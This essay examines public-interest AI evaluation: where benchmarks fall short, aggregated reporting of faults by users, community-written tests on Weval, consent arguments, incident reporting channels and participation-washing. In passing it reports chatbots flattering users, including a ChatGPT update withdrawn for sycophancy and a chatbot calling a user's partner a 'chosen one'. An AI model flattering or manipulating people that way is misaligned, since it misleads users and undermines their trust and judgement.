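# Public-interest AI evaluation: the case for public feedback, its limits, and whether it changes decisions

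## What public-interest AI evaluation is and which decisions it hopes to influence

Public-interest AI evaluation means judging AI systems by what matters to the people who use them or live with their effects. Those people often contribute to the evaluation by writing test questions, rating answers, reporting faults or responding to a government's call for comment. Supporters want the results to change the decisions of the companies that build AI and the officials who buy or regulate it. The idea is largely a reaction to the technical testing the AI industry relies on.

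### Evaluations and benchmarks

An AI evaluation is a systematic test or study of how an AI system behaves or what effects it has. A benchmark is a standardised evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for fixed datasets, tasks and metrics that let people compare models with one another and over time. For example, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. A program checks a model's answers against the correct ones, and the score is the percentage it gets right. Developers publish such scores when they release a model, and websites rank models by them.

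Most benchmarks come from university researchers, AI companies and specialist organisations. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks that traced the popular ones mainly to elite Western institutions and found that several over-represented men and Western places. A company can also fund a benchmark that tests its own models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems built by the organisation Epoch AI. Neither disclosed the funding until OpenAI released a model that it advertised partly by its FrontierMath score.

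Developers say much less about effects on society. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail evaluation reports gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because the team found the outside studies by searching for work on those topics, while developers scored zero for any topic they left out. The interviews are stronger evidence of a gap. One developer told the team that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

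People use benchmark scores to make decisions well outside research. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) lists release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy among their uses. Branford and Kraft point out that under the EU's AI Act, tests of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity help determine whether a high-risk system may go on the market.

### What benchmarks leave out

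Critics complain that a good score is a poor guide to what happens once people use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine. The team gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Much of the problem arose in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the team read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the relevant information.

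Neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients predicted this. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all well behind what people use now, so the 34.5% figure is a poor guide to current systems. The mismatch between exam scores and performance in actual use is more likely to hold.

A milder version of the gap appears in teaching. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tutors in a large programming course at Berkeley, using 10,235 pieces of student code. The tutors scored within six percentage points of each other on every item of a standard rubric of good teaching, but students acted on a larger share of one tutor's advice, by 9 to 21 points depending on the assignment. The university ran the tutors in different years, so some of that difference may come from the students. Students can also act on advice without learning from it.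 *StudentBench* (2026) cites a study in which AI help without safeguards improved students' mathematics practice but left them less able to do the work without it. It therefore measures AI tutors by giving real students an unaided test at the end, and few benchmarks do anything similar.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examines how well AI benchmarks cover the conditions of workplace tasks. In its example, a human resources employee must fix the service dates of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and several people's memories, and some are conflicting or confidential. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 23% claim to include any such organisational condition, and only 4 benchmarks include knowledge that colleagues hold. The share claiming to include any such condition is rising, and reaches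 33% among benchmarks from 2026. Barres and colleagues used a language model to tag the benchmark papers, so they would have missed any feature that a paper doesn't describe.

Researchers found all of these gaps without asking patients, students or office workers to write the questions. Such studies make a good case for watching real people use AI. Public-interest evaluation makes the further claim that those people should also help choose what gets tested.

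### Evaluation in the public interest

An evaluation counts as public-interest when its questions, data or judgements come from the people a system affects, or are chosen on their behalf by someone other than the firm selling the system. The people affected can far outnumber the users. For example, a welfare agency may score a family for risk with a system the family never signed up to use. "Public interest" has no fixed meaning. According to *Impact Matters!* (2026), many theorists think it has to be defined anew for each issue, through a process in which the public takes part.

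That definition covers projects that give the public very different amounts of say. Aspen Digital, which wants new benchmarks built around social needs, chose food security as its first subject after consulting sources that included a poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries. It planned to design the tests with food-security experts and AI researchers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 507 cases from local primary care in Kenya. Although the cases came from the affected setting, panels of physicians, not patients, decided what a good answer was.

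The public can contribute to AI evaluation in several ways. In community-written tests, people who know a setting write the questions and say what a good answer contains. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* gives the example of domestic-violence support networks in Mexico that need to know whether a model can sustain trauma-informed counselling in Spanish. The organisation's platform, Weval, lets people build such tests. People can also report problems they encounter when using AI. Aggregated individual reporting would give an AI product a permanent system for collecting these reports, analysing them together and acting when they show predefined findings. In preference votes, people choose the better of two answers, and their choices are used to rank models. In public red-teaming, members of the public try to make a system misbehave,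 and whose expertise counts is itself contested.

Surveys ask a sample of people the same questions, including many who would never have volunteered a view. Consultations invite anyone to comment on a proposal, usually in writing. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations or, sometimes, decisions. A vote takes seconds and records a preference, while an assembly gives people time to change their minds. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on public red-teaming, makes a related distinction between instrumental and deliberative feedback.

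### The decisions at stake

Developers make several of the decisions that advocates hope to influence. They write the rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec. They decide when to release a model, within legal limits, and usually whether to withdraw one, though a regulator or court may have the power to order a withdrawal. Public bodies, such as school districts and county welfare departments, decide whether to buy a system and on what terms. Legislators make the law, and regulators fill in its details. Aspen Digital aims to influence an earlier decision, which is what researchers try to build. A popular benchmark can affect that decision because it makes it easier to publish papers and win grants.

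Evidence that suits one of these readers may be useless to another. A county choosing between two products can use a test that ranks them, but a legislator considering whether counties should use such products on families at all needs to know what happens to those families.

### From an experience to a changed decision

Feedback can fail to influence a decision at any of several steps. Someone has to have an experience worth reporting and then report it. Someone else has to combine it with other reports. The result has to reach a reader with authority, who then has to decide differently because of it.

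The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes a fictional doctor in Mumbai, Dr Sharma, whose chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections from poor sanitation when the patient's symptoms point to an autoimmune condition. Sharma notices the error, but another doctor might miss it and so have nothing to report. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues gives reason to take this worry seriously. Users could barely tell the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad, as 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that users went on to list in their own answers.

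Sharma's next difficulty is that the clinic has no channel to the people who train the model. Even when a channel exists, people often don't use it. In the Berkeley course, students could rate the tutor after every failed submission, but only about 38% of the failed submissions in the sample have ratings. Somebody also has to group similar complaints, because a fault that shows up across several hundred of them can look like an oddity in just one. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write in *Reality Check* that many organisations lack the skills and methods to turn user reviews and complaints into product changes. These early losses would do little harm if the reports that got through resembled the ones that didn't, but there is usually no reason to assume they do.

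Good evidence can also fail to reach the people in charge. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that researchers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, documented harms with affected families, but no official record of the county's risk-scoring system shows that anyone raised, considered or rejected those harms. Officials may also fail to respond to feedback they do receive. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied government calls for comment on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 responses respectively. Officials did not appear responsive even to the few who took part.

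### What decision-makers promise

Public bodies have a common vocabulary for stating in advance how much say people will get. It comes from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), whose spectrum has five steps, each with a promise. The promises below follow IAP2 (2018).

| Step | Promise to the public | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | "We will keep you informed." | The organisation |
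| Consult | To keep people informed, listen to and acknowledge their concerns, and explain how their input influenced the decision | The organisation |
| Involve | To work with people so that the options directly reflect their concerns, and explain how their input influenced the decision | The organisation |
| Collaborate | To seek people's advice on solutions and build it into the decision "to the maximum extent possible" | The organisation |
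| Empower | "We will implement what you decide." | The public |

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* states that informing people, at one end of this scale, gives them no opportunity to participate, and that empowering them, at the other, is often not an option, because agencies generally may not delegate their authority. IAP2 has been revising the scale and surveyed practitioners on its proposals until 17 June (IAP2, 2026). JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant who took part in the discussions, reports that the final recommendations went to the association in late July. They would drop "inform" as a level, rename the other four, and apply two questions to every process: how much influence the public has and what decision-makers commit to in return. IAP2 had not adopted them at that point.

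The spectrum classifies promises, so it applies only where someone has made one. An ordinary call for written comments falls under "consult". A test that a group of nurses writes on Weval may have no place on the spectrum if no company has promised to read the result. An agency can also promise collaboration and then ignore what it hears, so a place on the spectrum isn't evidence that anything changed.

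### Three tests of influence

Public input has influence when it leads to a different decision than would have been made without it. Thanking people or quoting them in the final document is not enough. Nobody can observe the decision that would have been made without the input, so the evidence is always indirect. It can include a draft that changed on the points people raised, a reason the decision-maker gave at the time, or the absence of other pressure in the same direction. Schwartz and colleagues recommend that evaluators and the people concerned work out at the start what might happen without the evaluation. This is much harder to do afterwards, because a company may have planned the change anyway and has an incentive to credit its users.

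A trivial decision can pass that test, so the decision must also be important. Roos (2026), in *It is a sham process with participation*, interviewed 75 residents about municipal planning in the Norwegian Arctic and identified ten forms of citizen participation. Only two let people influence decisions, and those decisions were on matters less relevant to sustainability, which Norwegian planning law exists to promote. An AI developer could similarly let users vote on a chatbot's tone but decide alone whether to release it.

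Finally, the change has to last, because developers replace their models often and a fault fixed in one version can return in the next. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that the findings of workshops and public deliberations often end up as written reports. It proposes turning the findings into tests that developers can rerun on each new version. Good practice can also lapse. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported in detail on bias and harm for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for the most recent release they examined.

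## The case for public feedback

Advocates of public feedback make one claim about knowledge and another about legitimacy. The first is that people who use an AI system, or live with its effects, run into faults that its developers never thought to test for. The second is that these people deserve a say in how the system treats them, even if they have found nothing new. The claims are independent. A company that cares only about quality has a reason to collect complaints, and someone who doubts that ordinary users notice much can still think they have a right to object.

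### What users and bystanders know

Developers test for the failures they can imagine, and tests before release can't detect declines in performance that happen later. Schwartz and colleagues say people outside the company can identify these gradual declines, as well as unplanned uses and new risks.

Some of this knowledge comes from experience of a place or a job. The Collective Intelligence Project imagines a teacher in rural Montana whose school district requires an AI assistant. When the teacher asks for a biology lesson plan, the assistant suggests field trips to museums and zoos hours away. A tester in San Francisco might well pass that answer, because nothing in it is false. The organisation argues that AI companies can't write tests for every such setting, and that tests of particular settings lag well behind tests of reasoning or misuse.

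Bystanders can see problems that users can't. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone reporting that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The partner, who may believe it, is unlikely to complain.

People already share faults they find in AI systems on social media, which researchers call everyday algorithm auditing. This sometimes works. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained that it was too flattering. But faults get more attention on social media when they make a funny or alarming post. A fault that affects few people and looks dull in a screenshot will probably go unnoticed, which is the main reason Dai and colleagues want a purpose-built reporting system.

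There is some evidence that automated monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people could include the providers' own engineers, so the figure is better evidence of the limits of monitoring than of the public's contribution.

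The knowledge claim is weakest where the person affected can't see the fault, as often happened in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. A rejected loan applicant has a similar problem, because they don't know how the bank treated everyone else. Combining reports can help the applicant by revealing a pattern that no single person could see, but it can't help with errors that nobody suspects.

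### How aggregated individual reporting works

The proposal by Dai and colleagues begins with three roles. The evaluated system is the specific product that people report on, such as the algorithm a bank uses to decide on loans. The affected population is everyone who may report, in this example everyone who applies to that bank for a loan. The administrator is the organisation that collects and combines the reports, which could be the bank, a regulator or a campaign group.

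The system then works in three steps: reporting, analysis and action. The action step distinguishes it from a suggestion box, because the administrator has to decide which findings would call for a response and what the response would be.

The loan case, from an earlier paper by Dai and others, shows how this could work. Applicants who suspect discrimination report it and give their demographic details. The administrator then compares each group's share of reports with its share of applicants. Suppose one group makes up 10% of applicants but 25% of reports. Part of that gap could arise because members of the group are quicker to complain. But if they complain at most twice as readily as everyone else, that would raise their share of reports to only about 18%. The rest of the gap suggests that the bank is treating them worse.

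The administrator repeats this comparison as reports arrive, and frequent checking makes a chance cluster more likely to look meaningful. The earlier paper therefore uses a sequential hypothesis test, which starts from the assumption that no group is over-represented and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, for example to 5%. The administrator acts once the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. In this example, a campaign group would start gathering evidence for a discrimination case.

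Other faults can be found with less statistical analysis. A hospital might ask staff for free-text comments about an AI product that writes up appointments, sort the comments by topic, and discover that the product keeps making errors when it writes up visits about pregnancy complications. It could then warn its maternity staff and tell the supplier.

Dai and colleagues also argue that institutions take pooled numbers more seriously than individual stories. They point to Mozilla's RegretsReporter study of YouTube and to Fairfare, which pools rideshare drivers' pay data, as projects that made existing complaints harder to dismiss as isolated cases.

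Each existing scheme lacks part of the design. AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually handle each fault separately. Preference votes rank models but don't show what went wrong. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that had all three parts.

Dai and colleagues support the design by pointing to aviation and medicine, where organisations have used incident reports to change their procedures. Most of those reports come from pilots, doctors and other trained staff. We don't yet know whether millions of chatbot users would send in equally useful reports, and Dai and colleagues say that the only way to find out is to build such a system.

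### Who should run it

Who runs a reporting system affects what people can learn from it and what happens next. The table lists the options that Dai and colleagues describe.

| Administrator | Example | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | Check reports against its own data, then fix or withdraw the model | It can narrow the scope, ignore the findings or keep them private |
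| A client organisation | A hospital collects reports about an AI note-taking product | Change its own rules for using the product and press the supplier | It can't repair the product itself |
| An outsider | A regulator or campaign group collects reports about a loan algorithm | Publicise the problem, investigate or go to court | It may know little beyond what the reports contain |

A developer is best placed to fix a fault but has the most to lose from publicising it. A campaign group has little to lose from publicity but is poorly placed to fix the fault, and it may also run out of money. Foundations pay for many outside audits, and projects often close, as did UberCheats, a browser extension that checked whether Uber was underpaying its couriers.

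Dai and colleagues say least about client organisations, but they look promising. A hospital suffers directly when its notes are wrong, and it can threaten to stop paying for the product, but it may be reluctant to admit that it bought a bad one. A regulator avoids some of the campaign group's difficulties if the law lets it demand company data. Dai and colleagues' best working example is a government system.

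### Vaccine reports and bank complaints

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination in the United States. Analysts can learn very little from a single report of chest pain, because chest pain has many causes. They look for problems that people report more often than expected after a particular vaccine, then investigate further and publish a warning if necessary.

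Dai and colleagues use the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors noticed individual cases first, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped establish that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think the agencies could have confirmed this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start. The episode supports their case for aggregating reports, but it gives less support to the claim that public reports catch what experts miss, because doctors had already noticed cases.

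The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, passes each complaint to the bank or other company concerned, which has to respond. Unlike VAERS, this system promises the person complaining an answer. Dai and colleagues argue that this focus on individual cases leads to neglect of patterns across complaints. They write that the bureau doesn't directly analyse the complaints and that, to their knowledge, the database as a whole has not led to further enforcement or legislation.

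That goes too far. The 2010 law that created the bureau requires it to give Congress an analysis of complaints every year, and the bureau has long said that it uses complaints to supervise companies and enforce the law. A fairer contrast is that VAERS exists to find patterns, while the complaint database exists mainly to get individuals a response and also supplies evidence for other work. Dai and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that academics have found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together. The same data can be used to get individuals a response and to find patterns, if someone is assigned to look for patterns.

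Health agencies can tell whether 200 VAERS reports of myocarditis is a lot because they know roughly how many doses people have received and how common myocarditis is without a vaccine. An outsider collecting reports about a chatbot lacks this advantage because they don't know how many people asked it for medical advice last month. The developer does know, which is a strong reason to make developers share usage figures with whoever runs the reporting system.

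### Writing a test on Weval

Reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong. A test written on Weval, the Collective Intelligence Project's platform, can check models beforehand.

A test's author writes a file called a blueprint, or uses an editor on Weval's website for people who don't program. The blueprint contains prompts, the questions or conversations the models will be given. Each prompt can have a rubric, a list of points a good answer should include or avoid. For example, a rubric might require a tax assistant to ask at least one clarifying question before giving any advice. The author can name the models to test or accept a standard set.

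Weval sends the prompts to the models, and other AI models judge the answers. Weval's documentation lists two default judges, which rate how well each answer meets each point as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Test authors can also add exact checks, such as whether a particular word appears, and give some points or prompts more weight. Suppose a question about voting with a lost identity card has three equally weighted points. An answer that fully covers the first, half covers the second and misses the third scores (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.5. Weval averages such scores across the prompts to give each model a result. It also reruns public tests automatically, so people can see whether a new version of a model does worse.

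The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, describes testing models with grassroots groups and Factum, a civil-society organisation, before Sri Lanka's local elections that year. Factum supplied practical civic questions, such as who can vote, how to replace an identity card and how to report an election violation. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included the local context. A voter relying on one of them could have missed a deadline or gone to the wrong office, and a standard benchmark would be unlikely to reveal such errors.

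Local people supplied the questions for the Sri Lankan test, but Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* discloses that Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool, drafted the rubrics that define a good answer. If the test used the default settings, two more AI models marked the responses. This may not matter much for questions about identity cards, since anyone can compare the rubric with the official procedure. But the test also asks about the causes of Sri Lanka's civil war and allegations of genocide. The rubric for those questions depends on a judgement about what is fair, and local judgement would be most valuable there. The AI judges are another weak point, and the Collective Intelligence Project itself calls such judges "individually fragile and prone to biased outputs".

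Other projects give people more control over the criteria. The Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives to help create a test of political bias in the United States. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2025) describes Samiksha, a health benchmark in India in which community feedback helps determine what to test, how to build the test and how to score the answers. Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, and paid workers have made over 100,000 evaluations by hand. Using human evaluators answers the objection about AI judges, but a small community group could not afford it.

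Another argument, from the Collective Intelligence Project, is that a company can dismiss one doctor's test but not the gaps revealed by hundreds of them. This is a looser kind of aggregation than the one Dai and colleagues propose. Several hundred reports about one loan algorithm can yield a rate, but several hundred tests on different subjects, each with its own rubric, mostly yield a long list of problems. That list could still be very useful to a developer deciding what to fix.

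### Five ways to improve a study

In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) argue that involving the public can make quantitative studies better. Many scientists accept that public involvement is fair but worry that it makes research less rigorous. Matias and Price say the public can help with five parts of a study, which they call equipoise, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that uses statistics to document abuses.

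In medicine, equipoise means genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) uses the term for a condition in which people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its result. Equipoise comes before any data, so a county and the families it investigates might start by agreeing on what would count as evidence that a risk-scoring tool is unfair. If the county runs the study alone, the families have little reason to believe a favourable result.

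Evaluating an AI system means choosing numbers that reflect what people care about. A hospital might judge a system by whether it lowers the cost of care, on the theory that healthier patients cost less. But costs also fall when patients stop coming or doctors stop ordering screening tests. Patients and nurses are well placed to point this out.

The most detailed example of measurement comes from Chicago. For years the city's police department published only its own summaries of complaints against officers. In 2020 a judge ordered the release of the complaints themselves, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* describes how hundreds of volunteers read and categorised complaints, and data scientists trained a model on their labels to categorise the rest. The department's summaries had often made complaints sound less serious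 than they were. Incidents that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape were summarised as something more routine, such as an improper search. A model trained on the department's categories would have reproduced the same mistake.

The volunteers also noticed how many people complained that the police had failed to respond to reports of missing persons. Two researchers followed up with an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize. Nobody had set out to measure these complaints, so this is good evidence that outside readers can find problems that a study's designers weren't looking for.

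Explanation concerns why a system behaves as it does. In Matias's research on Reddit, for example, users' fact-checking can affect which stories the site's ranking algorithm promotes. Community members can suggest such mechanisms for researchers to test.

Public feedback can help researchers draw correct conclusions from their data. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union re-examined Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool and found that it unfairly labelled certain families "high risk". An overall accuracy score can hide that kind of error, since a tool may rank families well on average while treating one group badly. People who have dealt with the system can tell researchers which groups to compare. Similarly, website users can report that a site's design changed halfway through an experiment, a change whose effects researchers might otherwise attribute to whatever they were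 testing.

Finally, affected people can help interpret results and decide what to do about them. For example, a small rise in false alarms may seem more serious to a parent who knows what a child-welfare investigation involves than to someone reading a table of results.

Most of the cases come from projects that Matias and Price worked on, so they show that participation can improve a study, but not how often it does. Price's summary, that the data are clear and public participation improves the science of AI, is stronger than a set of selected examples can support. In the Chicago case, the volunteers didn't need to have suffered police abuse to recognise a description of sexual assault. Their independence from the police may have mattered most, and paid specialists could have been independent too. The discovery about missing persons is better evidence for participation, because it depended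 on many readers with different concerns.

### Consent after release

One argument for public feedback is that it makes decisions more legitimate, even if users notice nothing new. This argument usually appeals to trust. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 16 organisations whose guidance recommends involving outsiders partly because it increases public understanding and trust. It quotes the research institute Data & Society as saying that participation "adds legitimacy to decisions because people trust processes they understand and influence".

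Trust is a weak basis for this case, though, because people sometimes trust a process that gives them no influence, and a company can gain trust through good publicity. Dai and colleagues offer a better argument, based on the idea from political philosophy that governments need the consent of the people they govern. A government has to keep that consent for as long as it holds power, and citizens must have some way to withdraw it.

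Most projects that aim to make AI democratic ask for the public's views while a company is still designing a model, for instance on what rules the model should follow. Dai and colleagues compare this to voting in an election. They argue that early input is not enough, because people also need a way to object once the system is running and they can see what it does. Aggregated individual reporting would let them do so.

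How much consent reporting provides depends on what happens to the reports. Dai and colleagues borrow a scale for this, the Democracy Levels framework. At level 0, the reports have no effect. At level 1, the company accepts them but doesn't have to change anything. At level 2, certain findings automatically lead to a set response. Reporting comes close to withdrawing consent only at level 2, and even then the set response might be only an investigation.

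Comparing a large AI developer to a government is partly fair, because the developer makes rules that affect a huge number of people, can change them overnight, and doesn't let those people vote. But users who dislike a chatbot can switch to another the same day, while moving to another country is difficult and expensive. Leaving is a way to withdraw consent, and a company may respond faster to losing customers than to complaints.

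That reply fails for people who never chose the system. The Montana teacher has to use what the district requires, and a family can't opt out of a county's risk score. But in these cases the district or county holds the power, and it is part of government, so nobody needs an analogy to argue that it should answer to the public. The consent argument is therefore stronger against public bodies that use AI than against the companies that sell it to them.

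The comparison with democracy also leaves unclear who counts as a citizen. A democracy keeps a list of voters and gives each of them one vote, but no such list exists for the people affected by a chatbot, who live all over the world. Reports come from people with a complaint, and someone who sends ten may count for more than nine people who send none. Many people will never find the form, so silence doesn't mean consent. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a single "public" is contested and leave open whether reporting would give marginalised groups more power.

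A simpler principle would support most of what advocates of public feedback want: anyone who exposes other people to a risk should let them object and give them a reasoned reply. This applies to a hospital or a software company as easily as to a state. It gives people a right to be heard, but not a right to decide. Some advocates want people to have a right to decide as well. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, which sets out principles for evaluating AI in healthcare, says community members should have "genuine decision-making authority" over the criteria for evaluation, the measures of success and whether to deploy a system. People would need some authority of this kind to really be able to withdraw their consent.

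### Reporting channels in 2026

Someone who finds a fault in an AI system in 2026 has many places to report it but little help choosing between them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The forms range from 7 fields to 53, use different categories and often leave out details that would help fix the problem, such as whether the person used the model through its own website or inside another product.

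Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that some channels for reporting faults in AI models existed, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If specialists don't know about these channels, a patient or a teacher is unlikely to find them. Developers also seldom appear to share reports with one another, even when the same fault probably affects several companies' models, so a conscientious reporter has to fill in a separate form for each company.

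The team built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to deal with this. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Merely possessing such material can be a crime, so the tool directs those reports to the proper authorities instead of processing them. Everyone else sees only the questions relevant to their case, six of which are compulsory. The tool then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format, which the reporter can download or send to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases at once.

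Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design of FLARE-AI, and several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker repairs. They tested early versions with security researchers, who are much more used to writing such reports than the general public is. The tool keeps no central store of reports, which protects the people who use it but leaves the analysis and any action to whoever receives the report. FLARE-AI greatly improves the first of Dai and colleagues' three steps but doesn't cover the other two.

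Sidhu and colleagues note that anyone can also report incidents to the AI Incident Database and a similar database called AIAAIC, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that draws its incidents from the news. Some databases include events that could have caused harm, while others record only harm that has happened, so adding their totals would not give a meaningful rate.

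New laws concentrate on reports from companies to governments. The EU's AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a "serious incident" that causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition. The cases of the Sri Lankan voter with the wrong instructions and the teacher with the useless lesson plan would fall far below these thresholds.

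Established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, because these reports reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A patient who notices that a chatbot has suggested ten times the right dose, and doesn't take it, has the kind of information such a system would collect.

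## The case that feedback without decision power changes little

Some critics accept most of what advocates say about the public's knowledge but doubt that this knowledge makes much difference. They argue that companies and officials often know what people think and carry on anyway, because nobody can make them stop. On this view, better reporting systems would mainly produce more feedback that decision-makers ignore.

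The pace of AI development is a current example. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump nevertheless rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials make such decisions in private, without political accountability.

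Polls can overstate how much people care about an issue. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on food prices. A politician who expects this has little reason to act on the poll.

### Officials with no reason to respond

The political scientist Daniel Berliner makes a more general version of this point about incentives in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, which responds to the hope that technology can improve democracy by helping governments hear from more people. He agrees that politicians often misjudge what the public wants, but thinks they are unresponsive mainly because of how power is distributed. Where policymakers "have no incentive to do what citizens say", he argues, hearing from more citizens will do little to change their behaviour. It may even do harm by giving the process "a veneer of legitimacy" and distracting people from the underlying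 problem.

An official who runs a county's child-welfare hotline may lose their job if the county ignores a call and the child dies, but when the county investigates a family needlessly, the family suffers and few other people hear about it. The official therefore has a reason to prefer a screening tool that flags too many families. A thousand well-documented complaints about needless investigations wouldn't remove that reason, though a court ruling might.

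Berliner thinks feedback is sometimes useful. City governments often want to resolve residents' complaints, and agencies sometimes need the public to tell them about problems they haven't noticed. This suggests that feedback works best when the decision-maker wants to fix a problem and only lacks information. A hospital with a faulty AI note-taking product is in roughly that position, unlike a company that makes money from users who can't put its chatbot down.

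Some supporters of large-scale listening accept part of this argument. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets standards for governments that use AI to summarise thousands of public comments. Most of the standards concern the summary, which should preserve disagreement and let readers trace each point to the original comments. But they also require a clear connection between what a government hears and the important decisions it makes.

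### Participation-washing

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) describes participation-washing as engaging those affected "for theatrical purposes without real power or influence over the final decision".

The complaint is much older than modern AI. Berliner takes the phrase "window dressing" from Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 arranged forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Unlike the participation spectrum that public bodies use today, her ladder included sham participation.

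A consultation can be sincere even if it changes nothing, because a council may consider the comments with an open mind and still decide against the people who made them. A critic who calls a consultation participation-washing needs some evidence that no comment could have changed the result, for example that the council had already signed the contract.

Projects that give participants no authority are common. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI, most of which described projects that only consulted people. Participatory design, the tradition behind many of these projects, began with participants holding more power. Workers in the Scandinavian project UTOPIA had a legal agreement that was backed by their trade union and didn't depend on the employer's goodwill, whereas chatbot users who attend a developer's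 workshop have nothing comparable.

### Interviews inside AI companies

The best early evidence about AI companies comes from people who worked in them. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people, conducted between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, ranging from start-ups to large developers, and three were outside experts on participation. The team, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, mostly approached people who had shown an interest in participatory or responsible AI, and asked them to recommend others.

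The interviewees generally thought that public participation could help make AI good for society, but they described many obstacles. Participation required a lot of money and staff time. Efforts were scattered around each company, and nobody had much incentive to tell the outside world about them. Some interviewees worried about exploiting participants, who might give up their time and knowledge to benefit a profitable firm. Labs building general-purpose AI also can't easily tell whom to invite if they don't know where people will use their models. Groves and colleagues concluded that the labs' piecemeal approach gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

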